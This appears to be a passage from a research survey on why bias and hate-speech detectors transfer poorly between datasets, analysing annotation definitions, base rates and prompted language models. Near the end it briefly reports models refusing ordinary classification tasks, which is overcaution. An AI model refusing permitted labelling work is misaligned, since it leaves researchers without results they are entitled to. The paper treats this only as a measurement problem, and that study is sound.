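The method needs $S$ because two labelling rules can only be compared on texts that both datasets contain. To find such texts, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which dataset an example came from, and give the most weight to examples whose source it can't predict. One of their models, which predicts whether people have jobs, was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If people with the same characteristics are more likely to have jobs in one state than in the other, the middle term measures the effect on accuracy.

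Their experiments used census records and satellite images. Text datasets are harder because the same sentence rarely appears in two of them, so the method has to compare sentences that look similar. GUS and BABE probably have too few similar sentences, since a classifier could easily tell GUS's short machine-written statements from BABE's political news. BABE and BASIL are better candidates because both contain US political news. Two similar sentences may still have different labels, though, because BASIL's annotators had read the rest of the article.

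### The limit set by definitions

Suppose a detector has learned annotation scheme A, and a new dataset uses scheme B. Let $d$ be the label disagreement rate, the share of the new dataset's texts that the two schemes would label differently, and let $e$ be the share of the same texts that the detector labels incorrectly under A.

With only two labels, disagreements cancel in pairs. If the detector is wrong under A on a text that A and B label differently, it must have given B's label. It is therefore wrong under B only when exactly one of the two disagreements occurs. If $b$ is the share of texts where both occur,

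$$\text{error under B} = d + e - 2b$$

The overlap $b$ can't be negative, and it can't be larger than $d$ or $e$. This gives the limits

$$|d - e| \;\le\; \text{error under B} \;\le\; d + e$$

In a set of 1,000 texts with $d = 0.20$ and $e = 0.10$, the schemes disagree on 200 texts and the detector is wrong under A on 100. If those 100 are all texts on which the schemes agree, the detector makes 300 errors under B. If they are all disputed texts, it makes 100. If the detector has the same error rate under A on both kinds of text, 20 of the 100 are disputed texts and it makes 260 errors under B.

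A perfect learner of A has $e = 0$ and makes 200 errors under B. More training on A's labels can't reduce that number. In the best case, the detector makes half as many errors under B as the perfect learner, because all its errors on A are on items that B labels differently. A classifier can therefore score higher on A but transfer worse to B.

The rate $e$ refers to the new texts. If the detector's error on its home dataset is $e_0$, its error rises by

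$$(e - e_0) + (d - 2b)$$

The first bracket is the increase in the error rate due to the new texts under the old rule, and the second is the increase due to the new rule. With $e_0 = 0.05$ and the 260 errors above, the error rate rises by 0.21, of which 0.05 comes from the texts and 0.16 from the rule. A researcher can calculate this split only if the new texts have labels under both rules.

A well-known result in learning theory rests on the same reasoning. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put an upper limit on the error of a classifier $h$ on a target dataset $T$ when its training data came from a source dataset $S$. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, the limit is

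$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are error rates on the two datasets. $D$ measures how different the texts are, and researchers can estimate it without labels. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest total error across the two datasets that a single classifier of the chosen type can achieve.

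If the two datasets contain the same texts, any classifier will be wrong under one scheme or the other on each text that the schemes label differently. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least $d$, so $\lambda$ is at least $d$. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling rules to differ little in practice. Their opening example is a spam filter moved to a new user, which assumes that users generally agree about what is spam. Makers of bias datasets agree less about what counts as bias.

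When the texts differ, $\lambda$ can be small even though the rules conflict, because a flexible classifier could recognise which dataset a text comes from and apply that dataset's rule. This might happen with Majumdar and colleagues' pool. Unlabelled texts can't reveal such a conflict. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a way to estimate $\lambda$, but the method requires some labels from the target dataset.

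The same limits apply to a prompted model, since the derivation doesn't depend on how the detector came to follow scheme A. A model that followed a written definition perfectly would still be wrong on a share $d$ of the texts in a dataset with another definition. A user can replace the definition without retraining the model, but testing one fixed prompt on several datasets doesn't use that advantage.

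*Explain the Flag* (2026) tests a hate speech detector that prompts the language model Claude and adds descriptions of slurs to some of the prompts. Three annotators answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" for each text. On the English texts, the detector's F1 was 0.87 when borderline cases counted as hate speech and 0.62 when they did not. Precision fell from 0.98 to 0.47, although the texts, the annotators' answers and the detector's output stayed the same. Part of this fall is a base-rate effect, because fewer texts count as hateful under the narrower rule.

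### From BABE to BASIL

The BABE classifiers that Fahs and colleagues tested on BASIL illustrate these distinctions. The researchers labelled a BASIL sentence biased if it contained a marked passage of either type. The last three rows of the table give the scores of detectors that ignore the text, calculated from the two base rates.

| Detector | BABE macro-F1 | BASIL macro-F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
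| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa, NLI zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa-v3, NLI zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| DistilBERT, NLI zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| BART, NLI zero-shot | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
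| Flag nothing | 0.34 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Flag everything | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa's score drops more from BABE to BASIL than the zero-shot version's (0.15 against 0.09), but it is still 0.16 higher on BASIL. A small drop is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector. Zero-shot DeBERTa has the smallest drop of the eight models because its score on BABE was already about chance and had little room to fall.

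Fahs and colleagues give three possible causes for the drop and say their design can't separate them. The two datasets cover different articles, events and topics. BASIL also labels informational bias, while BABE targets lexical bias. Converting BASIL's marked passages into sentence labels may also have introduced errors. The first cause affects $P(x)$, and the other two affect $P(y \mid x)$.

Their list leaves out the base rate, which also changed a great deal. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) uses the same conversion and counts 1,623 biased sentences out of 7,977, or 20.3%, compared with 49% in BABE. The biased sentences are also mostly of one type. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) counts 1,221 sentences with informational bias and 448 with lexical bias. These add up to 46 more than the 1,623 biased sentences, so 46 must have both types,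 and the other 1,175 sentences with informational bias, 72% of all those labelled biased, have no lexical bias.

The base rate helps explain why two zero-shot models did worse on BASIL than a coin flip. Fahs and colleagues suggest that these models put most sentences into one class. That class must be "biased", because a model that put nearly everything into "not biased" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. Flagging 92% of sentences at random would give BART's score of 0.24, and flagging 80% would give DistilBERT's 0.32. Such a model can still get an average score on BABE. A detector that flags 95% of biased sentences and 80% of unbiased ones has a macro-F1 of 0.51 when half the sentences are biased, but only 0.35 at BASIL's base rate.

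The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much the base rate and the definitions could each contribute to fine-tuned RoBERTa's drop. The first three scores below are calculated by assuming that the classifier's error rate on BABE was the same in both classes, and by using BASIL's lexical labels as a stand-in for BABE's rule.

| Behaviour on BASIL | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Misses 15% of biased sentences and flags 15% of unbiased ones, as on BABE | 0.80 |
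| Finds 85% of lexical bias and flags 15% of everything else, including informational bias | 0.60 |
| Finds all lexical bias and flags nothing else | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa's actual score | 0.70 |

The lower base rate alone would reduce the score from 0.85 to 0.80, a third of the observed drop. If error rates on BABE were moderately unequal, the reduced score would be between about 0.77 and 0.83. The difference in definition could then lower the score by another 0.20, which is more than the entire drop. Even a perfect detector of lexical bias would reach only 0.67, because it would miss the 1,175 sentences that have only informational bias. On these assumptions, $d$ is 0.15.

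RoBERTa scored higher than that perfect detector, so it must have flagged some of the sentences with only informational bias. Quotations may explain this, because they contain almost half of BASIL's informational bias. A quoted attack on a politician often contains loaded words, which a classifier trained on BABE would probably flag. The different definitions therefore probably accounted for less than 0.20 of the drop.

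The remaining drop of about 0.10 can't be divided further by cause. BASIL's articles also contain factual sentences that are probably easier to classify as unbiased than BABE's neutral sentences on controversial topics. These easier sentences may make the effect of the new definition look smaller than it is.

The results come from one split of BABE and one random seed. The BABE test set has about 740 sentences, so sampling error alone gives the home score of 0.85 a margin of about ±0.03. The drops are much larger than that, but the difference between DistilBERT and BERT on BASIL is not meaningful. A second training run might produce a classifier with the same BABE score and a different BASIL score, and one run isn't enough to estimate how different. The home score also depends on the training procedure. Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached 0.93 with the same RoBERTa model by updating all its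 weights, tuning the training settings and averaging over five test sets.

### Counting only lexical bias

Fahs and colleagues suggest testing on lexical bias alone as a next step. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024) had already done so in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on BABE and tested it on BASIL, counting sentences with only informational bias as unbiased. This brings BASIL's labels closer to BABE's definition, so the score should recover if informational bias was the main cause of the drop.

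The classifier's F1 on biased sentences fell from 0.838 on BABE to 0.235 on BASIL. Much of this fall comes from the low share of biased sentences in BASIL, which is under 6% when only lexical bias counts. With its BABE error rates unchanged, the classifier's F1 on BASIL would have been about 0.47. Most of the remaining fall comes from recall, which halved from 0.77 to 0.38. The published scores imply that the share of unbiased sentences it flagged rose only slightly, from about 9% to 11%.

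Two other classifiers help explain the low recall. Horych and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa on about 34,000 news sentences labelled by three language models, whose prompts included examples from BABE. Fan and colleagues, who built BASIL, trained BERT on it.

| Classifier | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 on BASIL's lexical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | BABE | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
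| RoBERTa | Sentences labelled by language models | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| BERT | BASIL | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Although BERT was trained on BASIL's texts and labels, it found no more of the lexical bias than the classifier trained on BABE. Much of the apparent failure to transfer is therefore due to BASIL being difficult for any classifier that reads one sentence at a time. BERT is an older model and had few biased examples to learn from, so a newer model might do better. Even so, measuring a transfer gap requires a baseline trained on the target dataset. The BABE-trained classifier's F1 is 0.60 lower on BASIL than on BABE, but only 0.08 lower than BERT's on BASIL.

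Roughly eleven times as much training text raised F1 by only 0.02. This suggests that a shortage of training sentences is not the main problem, although the labels from language models may have been less accurate. Each RoBERTa result comes from a single training run.

Horych and colleagues report that their two classifiers often flagged informational bias, which fits the explanation based on quotations, but their results are hard to reconcile with Fahs and colleagues' 0.70. For the BABE classifier to reach that score when both types of bias count, about 490 of its roughly 850 false alarms would have to be sentences with only informational bias. It would then have flagged 42% of such sentences, compared with 38% of those with lexical bias. The two teams trained their classifiers differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but neither score settles how well classifiers transfer from BABE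 to BASIL.

### Same texts, different rules

Giving the same texts to annotators with different definitions removes any difference in $P(x)$. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, with 354 people in the United States and 300 news articles. For each of four categories of bias (linguistic, gender, political and context), they defined three different concepts, each in a short and a long version. Each person rated six articles for all four categories on a scale from 1 to 6, using one randomly assigned definition per category.

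The concept described in the definition affected ratings most for linguistic bias. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or stresses who did something, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. For political bias, the averages differed by at most 0.19. Longer definitions made little difference in any category. Raters received their definitions at random, so these differences are good evidence that definitions change labels.

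The effect is small compared with ordinary disagreement between raters. The choice of concept explains about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and around 1% or less in the other categories. Across all categories, two people rating the same article with the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average. The study used ratings rather than yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't give a value for $d$. Wessel and colleagues found that ratings shifted most for borderline articles in three of the four categories, so $d$ will probably be larger for datasets with many borderline texts.

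Four prompted language models did the same task. For linguistic bias, the choice of concept moved the models' average ratings by 1.1 to 1.5 points and people's by about 0.8. A prompted model that responds this strongly to the definition it is given will also disagree with a dataset that uses a different one.

A simpler test needs no new data. BABE's first 1,700 sentences have labels from crowdworkers and from annotators whom Spinde and colleagues trained. Researchers could train one classifier on each set of labels, then score both classifiers against each set on the same held-out sentences. Because the texts would be identical, any difference between a classifier's two scores would come from the labels.

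Research on hate speech gives mixed evidence about how much definitions matter. *Explain the Flag* had annotators relabel texts from existing datasets under one definition because it found the original labels unusable for its test. Many French and Greek texts labelled positive were aggressive or toxic without attacking a group, while many English texts labelled negative did attack one. Because the labels departed from the new definition in both directions, changing the decision threshold can't fix the mismatch.

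*DefVerify* (2024), by contrast, reports that classifiers trained on one hate speech dataset and tested on others did not transfer better between datasets with similar written definitions than between those with dissimilar ones. The test measured only how many of the hateful texts the classifiers found, so it missed any false alarms caused by a broader definition. The written definition may also differ from what a classifier has learned. One classifier had low recall for hate against dominant groups, even though its dataset's definition explicitly covers it.

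A study can isolate a different cause and still leave these three mixed together. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* separates the effect of changing language from the effect of changing dataset when a classifier moves from the English tweets of OLID to the multilingual dataset MLMA. The paper calls the drop on MLMA's English part the "dataset effect" and finds that it is much larger than the effect of language.

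That dataset effect includes new texts, a new labeling rule and a very different base rate. About a third of OLID's training tweets are offensive, compared with 88% of the English MLMA texts, partly because the conversion counts every label except plain "normal" as offensive. A detector that classified 81% of each class correctly would match the classifier's macro-F1 of 0.795 on OLID at that dataset's base rate. The same detector would score 0.69 at MLMA's base rate, even if the unfamiliar texts and definitions had no effect.

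For BABE and BASIL, the most direct test would be to have BABE's trained annotators label a random sample of BASIL sentences under their own guidelines. Comparing their labels with BASIL's would give $d$, and running a BABE classifier on the same sentences would give $e$ and the overlap $b$. With 500 sentences, an estimate of $d$ near 0.15 would have a margin of error of about 0.03. BABE's annotators labelled around 40 sentences an hour, so each would need less than two working days to label all 500.

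## Which definition of bias a prompted model applies

A classifier fine-tuned on BABE applies something close to BABE's definition of bias to every text. A prompted model hasn't been fine-tuned on a dataset with its own definition, so if the prompt asks only "Is this sentence biased?", the model uses what it learned about the word in training, where people use "biased" to describe slanted news, prejudice against groups and faulty statistics.

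Bryskina, Songailaitė and Mandravickaitė (2026), in *Evaluating Bias Detection in Lightweight LLMs*, tested whether eleven small open models could label sentences from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a third dataset as biased or unbiased and name the type of bias. Models got wrong "Bob had a hard time trying to learn how to cook", which is labelled a gender stereotype, and a sentence crediting someone called Jamal with an athletic play, which is labelled a racial stereotype. A model that calls these sentences unbiased may have missed a stereotype, or it may have used a definition that requires a claim about a group, and its score can't show which.

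Models differ in the definitions they apply by default. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine language models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how close each explanation was to the written definitions of six toxicity datasets. With differences between datasets removed, models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition labelled that dataset more accurately ($r = 0.41$, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62). The correlation is moderate, and a model may not classify text the way its explanation implies. But the correlation stayed positive when the prompt included the dataset's definition, which suggests that a written definition doesn't fully replace the model's own.

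A user can try to replace a prompted model's default definition of bias by including a written definition or labelled examples in the prompt, without retraining the model. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) describes this as the appeal of moderation models that take instructions, because the same model can serve platforms with different rules.

### Five datasets, with and without written rules

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test of what written rules add in social bias detection. They compared five existing classifiers with three prompted models, and ran each prompted model with and without the rules. The classifiers were the ToxiGen classifier and four moderation tools: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and services from OpenAI and Microsoft. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average across the four datasets other than ToxiGen.

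| Detector | ToxiGen | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus | RedditBias | Average without ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 90.3 | 41.3 | 55.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.3 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 49.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 60.9 | 25.5 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 57.1 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 49.3 | 55.3 | 47.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 56.2 | 27.3 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 33.1 |
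| GPT-4o, no rules | 66.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, no rules | 50.2 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 59.6 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no rules | 70.3 | 45.0 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o, with rules | 68.4 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 70.9 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, with rules | 63.3 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with rules | 70.8 | 62.4 | 93.6 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

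The ToxiGen classifier is by far the best detector on its home dataset but does poorly on the other four. Prompting alone doesn't solve this problem. When prompted without rules, GPT-4o averages only four points more than the classifier on those four datasets, and the two smaller models average less than the classifier.

With rules, GPT-4o's lead grows to 23 points, so the rules account for about four fifths of that lead. The rules also make the prompted models score almost the same, with averages of 74% to 75% instead of 48% to 57%. BiasGuard, which Fan and colleagues trained to reason through the same rules, averages 76%.

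The rules helped less on ToxiGen. They raised Llama-3-8B's score by 13 points, but GPT-4o's by less than two and DeepSeek's by less than one. All three models still scored far below the classifier trained on that dataset.

### False alarms on one dataset, misses on another

Fan and colleagues also report an "over-fairness" score, which they describe as the "ratio of wrong positive prediction". They don't specify what they divide by. The numbers fit best if the score is the share of all test texts that a detector wrongly flagged, in which case the remaining errors are misses. On that reading, two of the datasets look very different, with both kinds of error given as a percentage of all texts:

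| Detector | Implicit Toxicity: false alarms | Implicit Toxicity: misses | SBIC: false alarms | SBIC: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 4 | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0 | 74 | 12 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, no rules | 5 | 41 | 40 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, no rules | 3 | 66 | 42 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no rules | 22 | 33 | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, with rules | 6 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B, with rules | 3 | 26 | 0 | 12 |
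| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with rules | 8 | 30 | 0 | 6 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the prompted models' poor results without rules mainly to over-fairness. This explanation holds for SBIC, but on Implicit Toxicity, whose texts express prejudice indirectly, GPT-4o missed about eight biased texts for every false alarm. It also had more misses than false alarms on the Gab Hate Corpus (22% against 16%) and RedditBias (29% against 17%).

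The rules mostly reduced misses on Implicit Toxicity and false alarms on SBIC. They did more than make the models stricter or more lenient overall, because that would have helped on one dataset and hurt on the other.

The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of each dataset is biased. The paper doesn't state this, but the detectors' errors set limits on it. The biased texts that OpenAI's tool missed make up 74% of Implicit Toxicity, and the unbiased texts that DeepSeek wrongly flagged make up 22%, so between 74% and 78% of the dataset is biased. The same reasoning puts the share in SBIC at about 39%. A program that flagged everything would therefore be right on about 76% of Implicit Toxicity, and one that flagged nothing would be right on about 61% of the SBIC sample. No detector without rules reached either figure, and GPT-4o with rules only matched the first.

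The rules appear more helpful when measured by balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate. With the rules, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rises from about 0.63 to 0.75 on Implicit Toxicity and from about 0.65 to 0.78 on SBIC. These are estimates, because they depend on a reading of the over-fairness score that one published entry (ShieldGemma's on the Gab Hate Corpus) doesn't fit. The SBIC sample also seems small, since nearly all its percentages are multiples of 0.4, as they would be with 250 texts. A sample of that size gives each accuracy a margin of error of about six points, but the gains on SBIC are much larger, at 23 to 42 points.

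### What the rules contain

The prompt sets out a detailed procedure as well as a definition. The model identifies the group and what the text attributes to it, then checks the text against a definition of the relevant type of bias. Next, it determines whether the sentence asserts a prejudice, reports somebody else's, mocks it or denies it. It then applies seven standards and gives a verdict. In two short examples, a claim that all Muslims are terrorists counts as biased, and a report of Africans trafficking Africans in Libya does not.

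The last of the seven standards is a warning against "overprotective judgments". Under it, offensive language in a quarrel between individuals does not count as an attack on a group, and a text that criticises a prejudice does not count as biased. SBIC contains many insults aimed at individuals, so this standard may explain much of the drop in false alarms there. One other standard treats subjective words such as "bad" and "better" as signs of bias, and another treats opinions without evidence the same way. These two criteria are closer to media bias than to prejudice against a group.

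The models received the definition, steps, examples and warning together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the definition. Fan and colleagues also wrote the rules and chose the datasets. If they adjusted the wording after seeing results on these datasets, the gain would be smaller on new ones.

### Does a dataset's own definition help?

Fan and colleagues used the same rules for all five datasets. Researchers who put each dataset's own definition in the prompt have found much smaller effects.

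Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 published definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and whether hate can be implicit. From these elements they built uniformly worded definitions of increasing detail. They tested three models on HateCheck (synthetic test sentences), *Learning from the Worst* (deliberately difficult examples) and *Measuring Hate Speech* (real social media posts). Each test had 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful. The table gives macro-F1.

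| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Range for 17 constructed definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HateCheck | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | Learning from the Worst | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | HateCheck | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | Learning from the Worst | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53–0.62 |
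| Mistral-7B | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Flan-T5-XL | HateCheck | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Learning from the Worst | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74–0.76 |

Prompting with the dataset's own definition worked better than prompting with no definition in only four of the nine cases, three of them with Flan-T5, and it was never the best definition tested. The top of each range overstates how well the constructed definitions work, because the best of 17 will look good partly by chance. Adding detail to the definition didn't reliably help either.

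Casanova and colleagues found a similarly small gain on five toxicity datasets. Adding each dataset's definition to the prompt raised average accuracy over nine models from 80.3% to 82.0%. It didn't help the models rank toxic texts above harmless ones (AUC went from 0.868 to 0.864). Definitions, examples and automatically tuned prompts together corrected only 35% of the errors made without them. Errors made with over 90% confidence were the hardest to correct, and prompting fixed about 21% of them.

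One reason for the contrast with Fan and colleagues' 18 to 26 points is that Casanova and colleagues' zero-shot prompt named the concept that each dataset labels, such as "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". Such a word already conveys much of the definition, and more than "biased" does, particularly for datasets whose annotators labelled offence or hate. Casanova and colleagues' test also left little room for accuracy to rise, because most of the texts are harmless and a program that flagged nothing would average 76% accuracy.

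### Giving a label the wrong definition

A model can score well without using the definition in its prompt, because the label's name, the definition and any examples usually imply the same answer. To find out which of them the model uses, researchers have to test cases where they imply different answers.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested how language models use codebooks, the documents in which political scientists define their categories. In one test they replaced informative labels such as "riot" with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", so that only the definitions carried meaning. In another they paired each label with a different category's definition. Two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, classified reports of political violence in Pakistan less accurately in both tests.

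In a third test, Halterman and Keith added an arbitrary exception to the codebook (a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant) and a sentence about elephants to the document. A model passed only if it also answered correctly when the exception, the elephant sentence or both were absent. Both models did poorly. Mistral also gave a "welfare" label to a text about education funding, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. Bias guidelines often contain such exceptions, for example for quotations or criticism of a stereotype.

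Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a quantitative version of the shuffling test. They attached every definition to a different label in ten random arrangements and gave Mistral-7B 1,000 documents from each of three datasets.

| Texts | Labels | Follows the new definition | Keeps the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
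| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Picking labels at random would match the new definition in 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of cases, so the model hardly followed the new definitions. The larger Llama-3.3-70B followed them more often on the first two datasets (24.5% on each), but still kept the original label about twice as often. It never followed the new definition on the manifestos. Those figures come from 200 documents and one arrangement.

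Fine-tuning on the original labels made this worse. It raised the share of answers that kept the original label by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and dataset. It reliably raised agreement with the new definitions in only one combination, by 2 points. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on one dataset and later changes the definition in the prompt may therefore find that the change has little effect.

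*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) reports a swap test closer to bias detection, using HateXplain's three labels of hate speech, offensive and normal. GPT-4 reached a Matthews correlation of 0.42 with the annotators' labels when given the correct definitions, and averaged 0.27 with swapped definitions. If the three classes were equally common, a model that followed every swapped definition perfectly would average about −0.2. GPT-4 therefore seems to have mostly kept the usual meanings, although the swapped definitions lowered its agreement with the annotators. The paper instead concludes that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt.

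### Moving the boundary instead

Real definitions of bias differ on where bias begins. Mishra and colleagues note that their test, which defines "biased" as "free of bias", doesn't cover changes of that kind. Prompted models respond much more to those changes than to the reversed definition.

Casanova and colleagues gave models definitions that belong to other datasets. Two narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on a protected group, lowered the share of texts flagged by 7 and 12 percentage points. A broad definition of toxicity in online games, which covers any disruptive behaviour, raised the share by 13 points. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, averaging between 85% and 91% under every definition, so users can't rely on low confidence to warn them that a definition is wrong for the dataset.

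Averaged over all five datasets, accuracy varied by about 6 points between definitions, roughly as much as between models. The paper concludes that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, but it bases this on an uneven comparison between a 17-point range across definitions on a single dataset, news comments from Fox News, and a 5-point average difference between models.

The best evidence on media bias comes from an experiment by Wessel and colleagues, who gave people and models three different concepts for each category of bias. Ratings ran from 1 to 6, and the table shows the largest difference that the choice of concept made to the average rating.

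| Raters | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The definition affected the models' ratings more than people's in every case but one. The exception was Llama on gender bias, where it rated almost every article close to 1, so its ratings had little room to change. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people combine the definition with their general sense of what bias is, while models apply its wording more literally.

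This can be reconciled with the shuffling tests because some terms are vaguer than others. "Riot" has a fairly fixed meaning, so a definition that contradicts it has to override what the model learned about the word. "Linguistic bias" could mean loaded words, evasive grammar or demeaning labels, so a definition can pick one of these without contradicting what the model learned. "Bias" is at least as vague, so a written definition probably has more influence in bias detection than the shuffling tests alone suggest.

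Ratings that respond strongly to the definition can still be wrong. The models' ratings of individual articles correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.26 to 0.51). GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.82), so agreement between two models is poor evidence that either would agree with human annotators.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model from 2026 in any of these studies. The shuffling tests used GPT-4 and open models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues and Casanova and colleagues prompted models from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models may follow an unusual definition more faithfully, so the shuffling tests most need repeating.

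### Examples also define the task

Labelled examples can override a written definition. Mishra and colleagues put 8 to 20 training texts into each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the document being classified. When they moved the definitions to new labels but left the examples with their original labels, Mistral's weighted F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70.

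Examples in a prompt also convey a dataset's annotation scheme without describing it. On two of the three datasets, Mishra and colleagues compared the model with a simple vote, which gave each document the most common label among its retrieved examples. The vote alone achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement the examples had made to Mistral's score. The gains that Majumdar and colleagues got from retrieved examples may also come partly from the examples' labels.

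When a user changes the definition of bias in a prompt, examples labelled under the old definition will make the model more likely to keep applying it, so the user has to relabel or remove them.

### Wording, false alarms and refusals

Two definitions with the same content can give different results. The official definition of *Measuring Hate Speech* contains the same elements as the basic definition that Melis and colleagues wrote, yet Llama-3 scored 0.74 with the first and 0.71 with the second. Halterman and Keith found that all four of their models changed some answers when the categories appeared in a different order. Automatic tuning doesn't reliably solve this problem. In Casanova and colleagues' test, software that selected examples for the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 72.3%.

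Adding a clause can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that attacks on a person's character or opinions are not hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 35% to 23%. But it then missed more real hate, and its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spellings rose from 21% to 29%.

Prompted models are especially prone to flagging harmless texts that mention a group. Llama-3, the best of the three models on HateCheck, wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that condemn hate speech, such as one that calls anybody who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Melis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still reacts to particular words and phrases. Giving Llama-3 definitions made it flag more harmless text overall. Majumdar and colleagues found that general-purpose models also wrongly flagged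 many texts, even though the policy in the prompt listed safe cases.

These results don't establish that a group's name alone triggers the false alarms, because the sentences that condemn hate also quote it, and Majumdar and colleagues' unbiased texts include stories that reverse a stereotype. A cleaner test would change only the group in plain sentences such as "My neighbour is Muslim" and compare how often the model flags each version.

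Some models decline to answer, which a fine-tuned classifier can't do. Mistral refused so often in Melis and colleagues' experiment that they used software to restrict its output to the permitted labels. GPT-4 declined to classify when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it contradictory definitions for a reasoning task, although it answered when given incorrect definitions on HateXplain. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites earlier work in which some models detected toxicity accurately but refused often enough to limit their use.

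Refusals also affect the score. If a model answers 90% of the texts and gets 80% of those right, its accuracy is 80% when researchers leave out the refusals and 72% when they count them as errors. The 80% figure can be seriously misleading if the model refuses mainly the most hateful texts, because it excludes them. Forcing an answer avoids this problem, but the forced answer may differ from the one the model would otherwise have given.

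### Exposure to public benchmarks

Most of the datasets in these tests were public before developers trained the models, so the training data may include the texts, their labels or the paper that explains the definition. Any of these could raise a model's zero-shot score.

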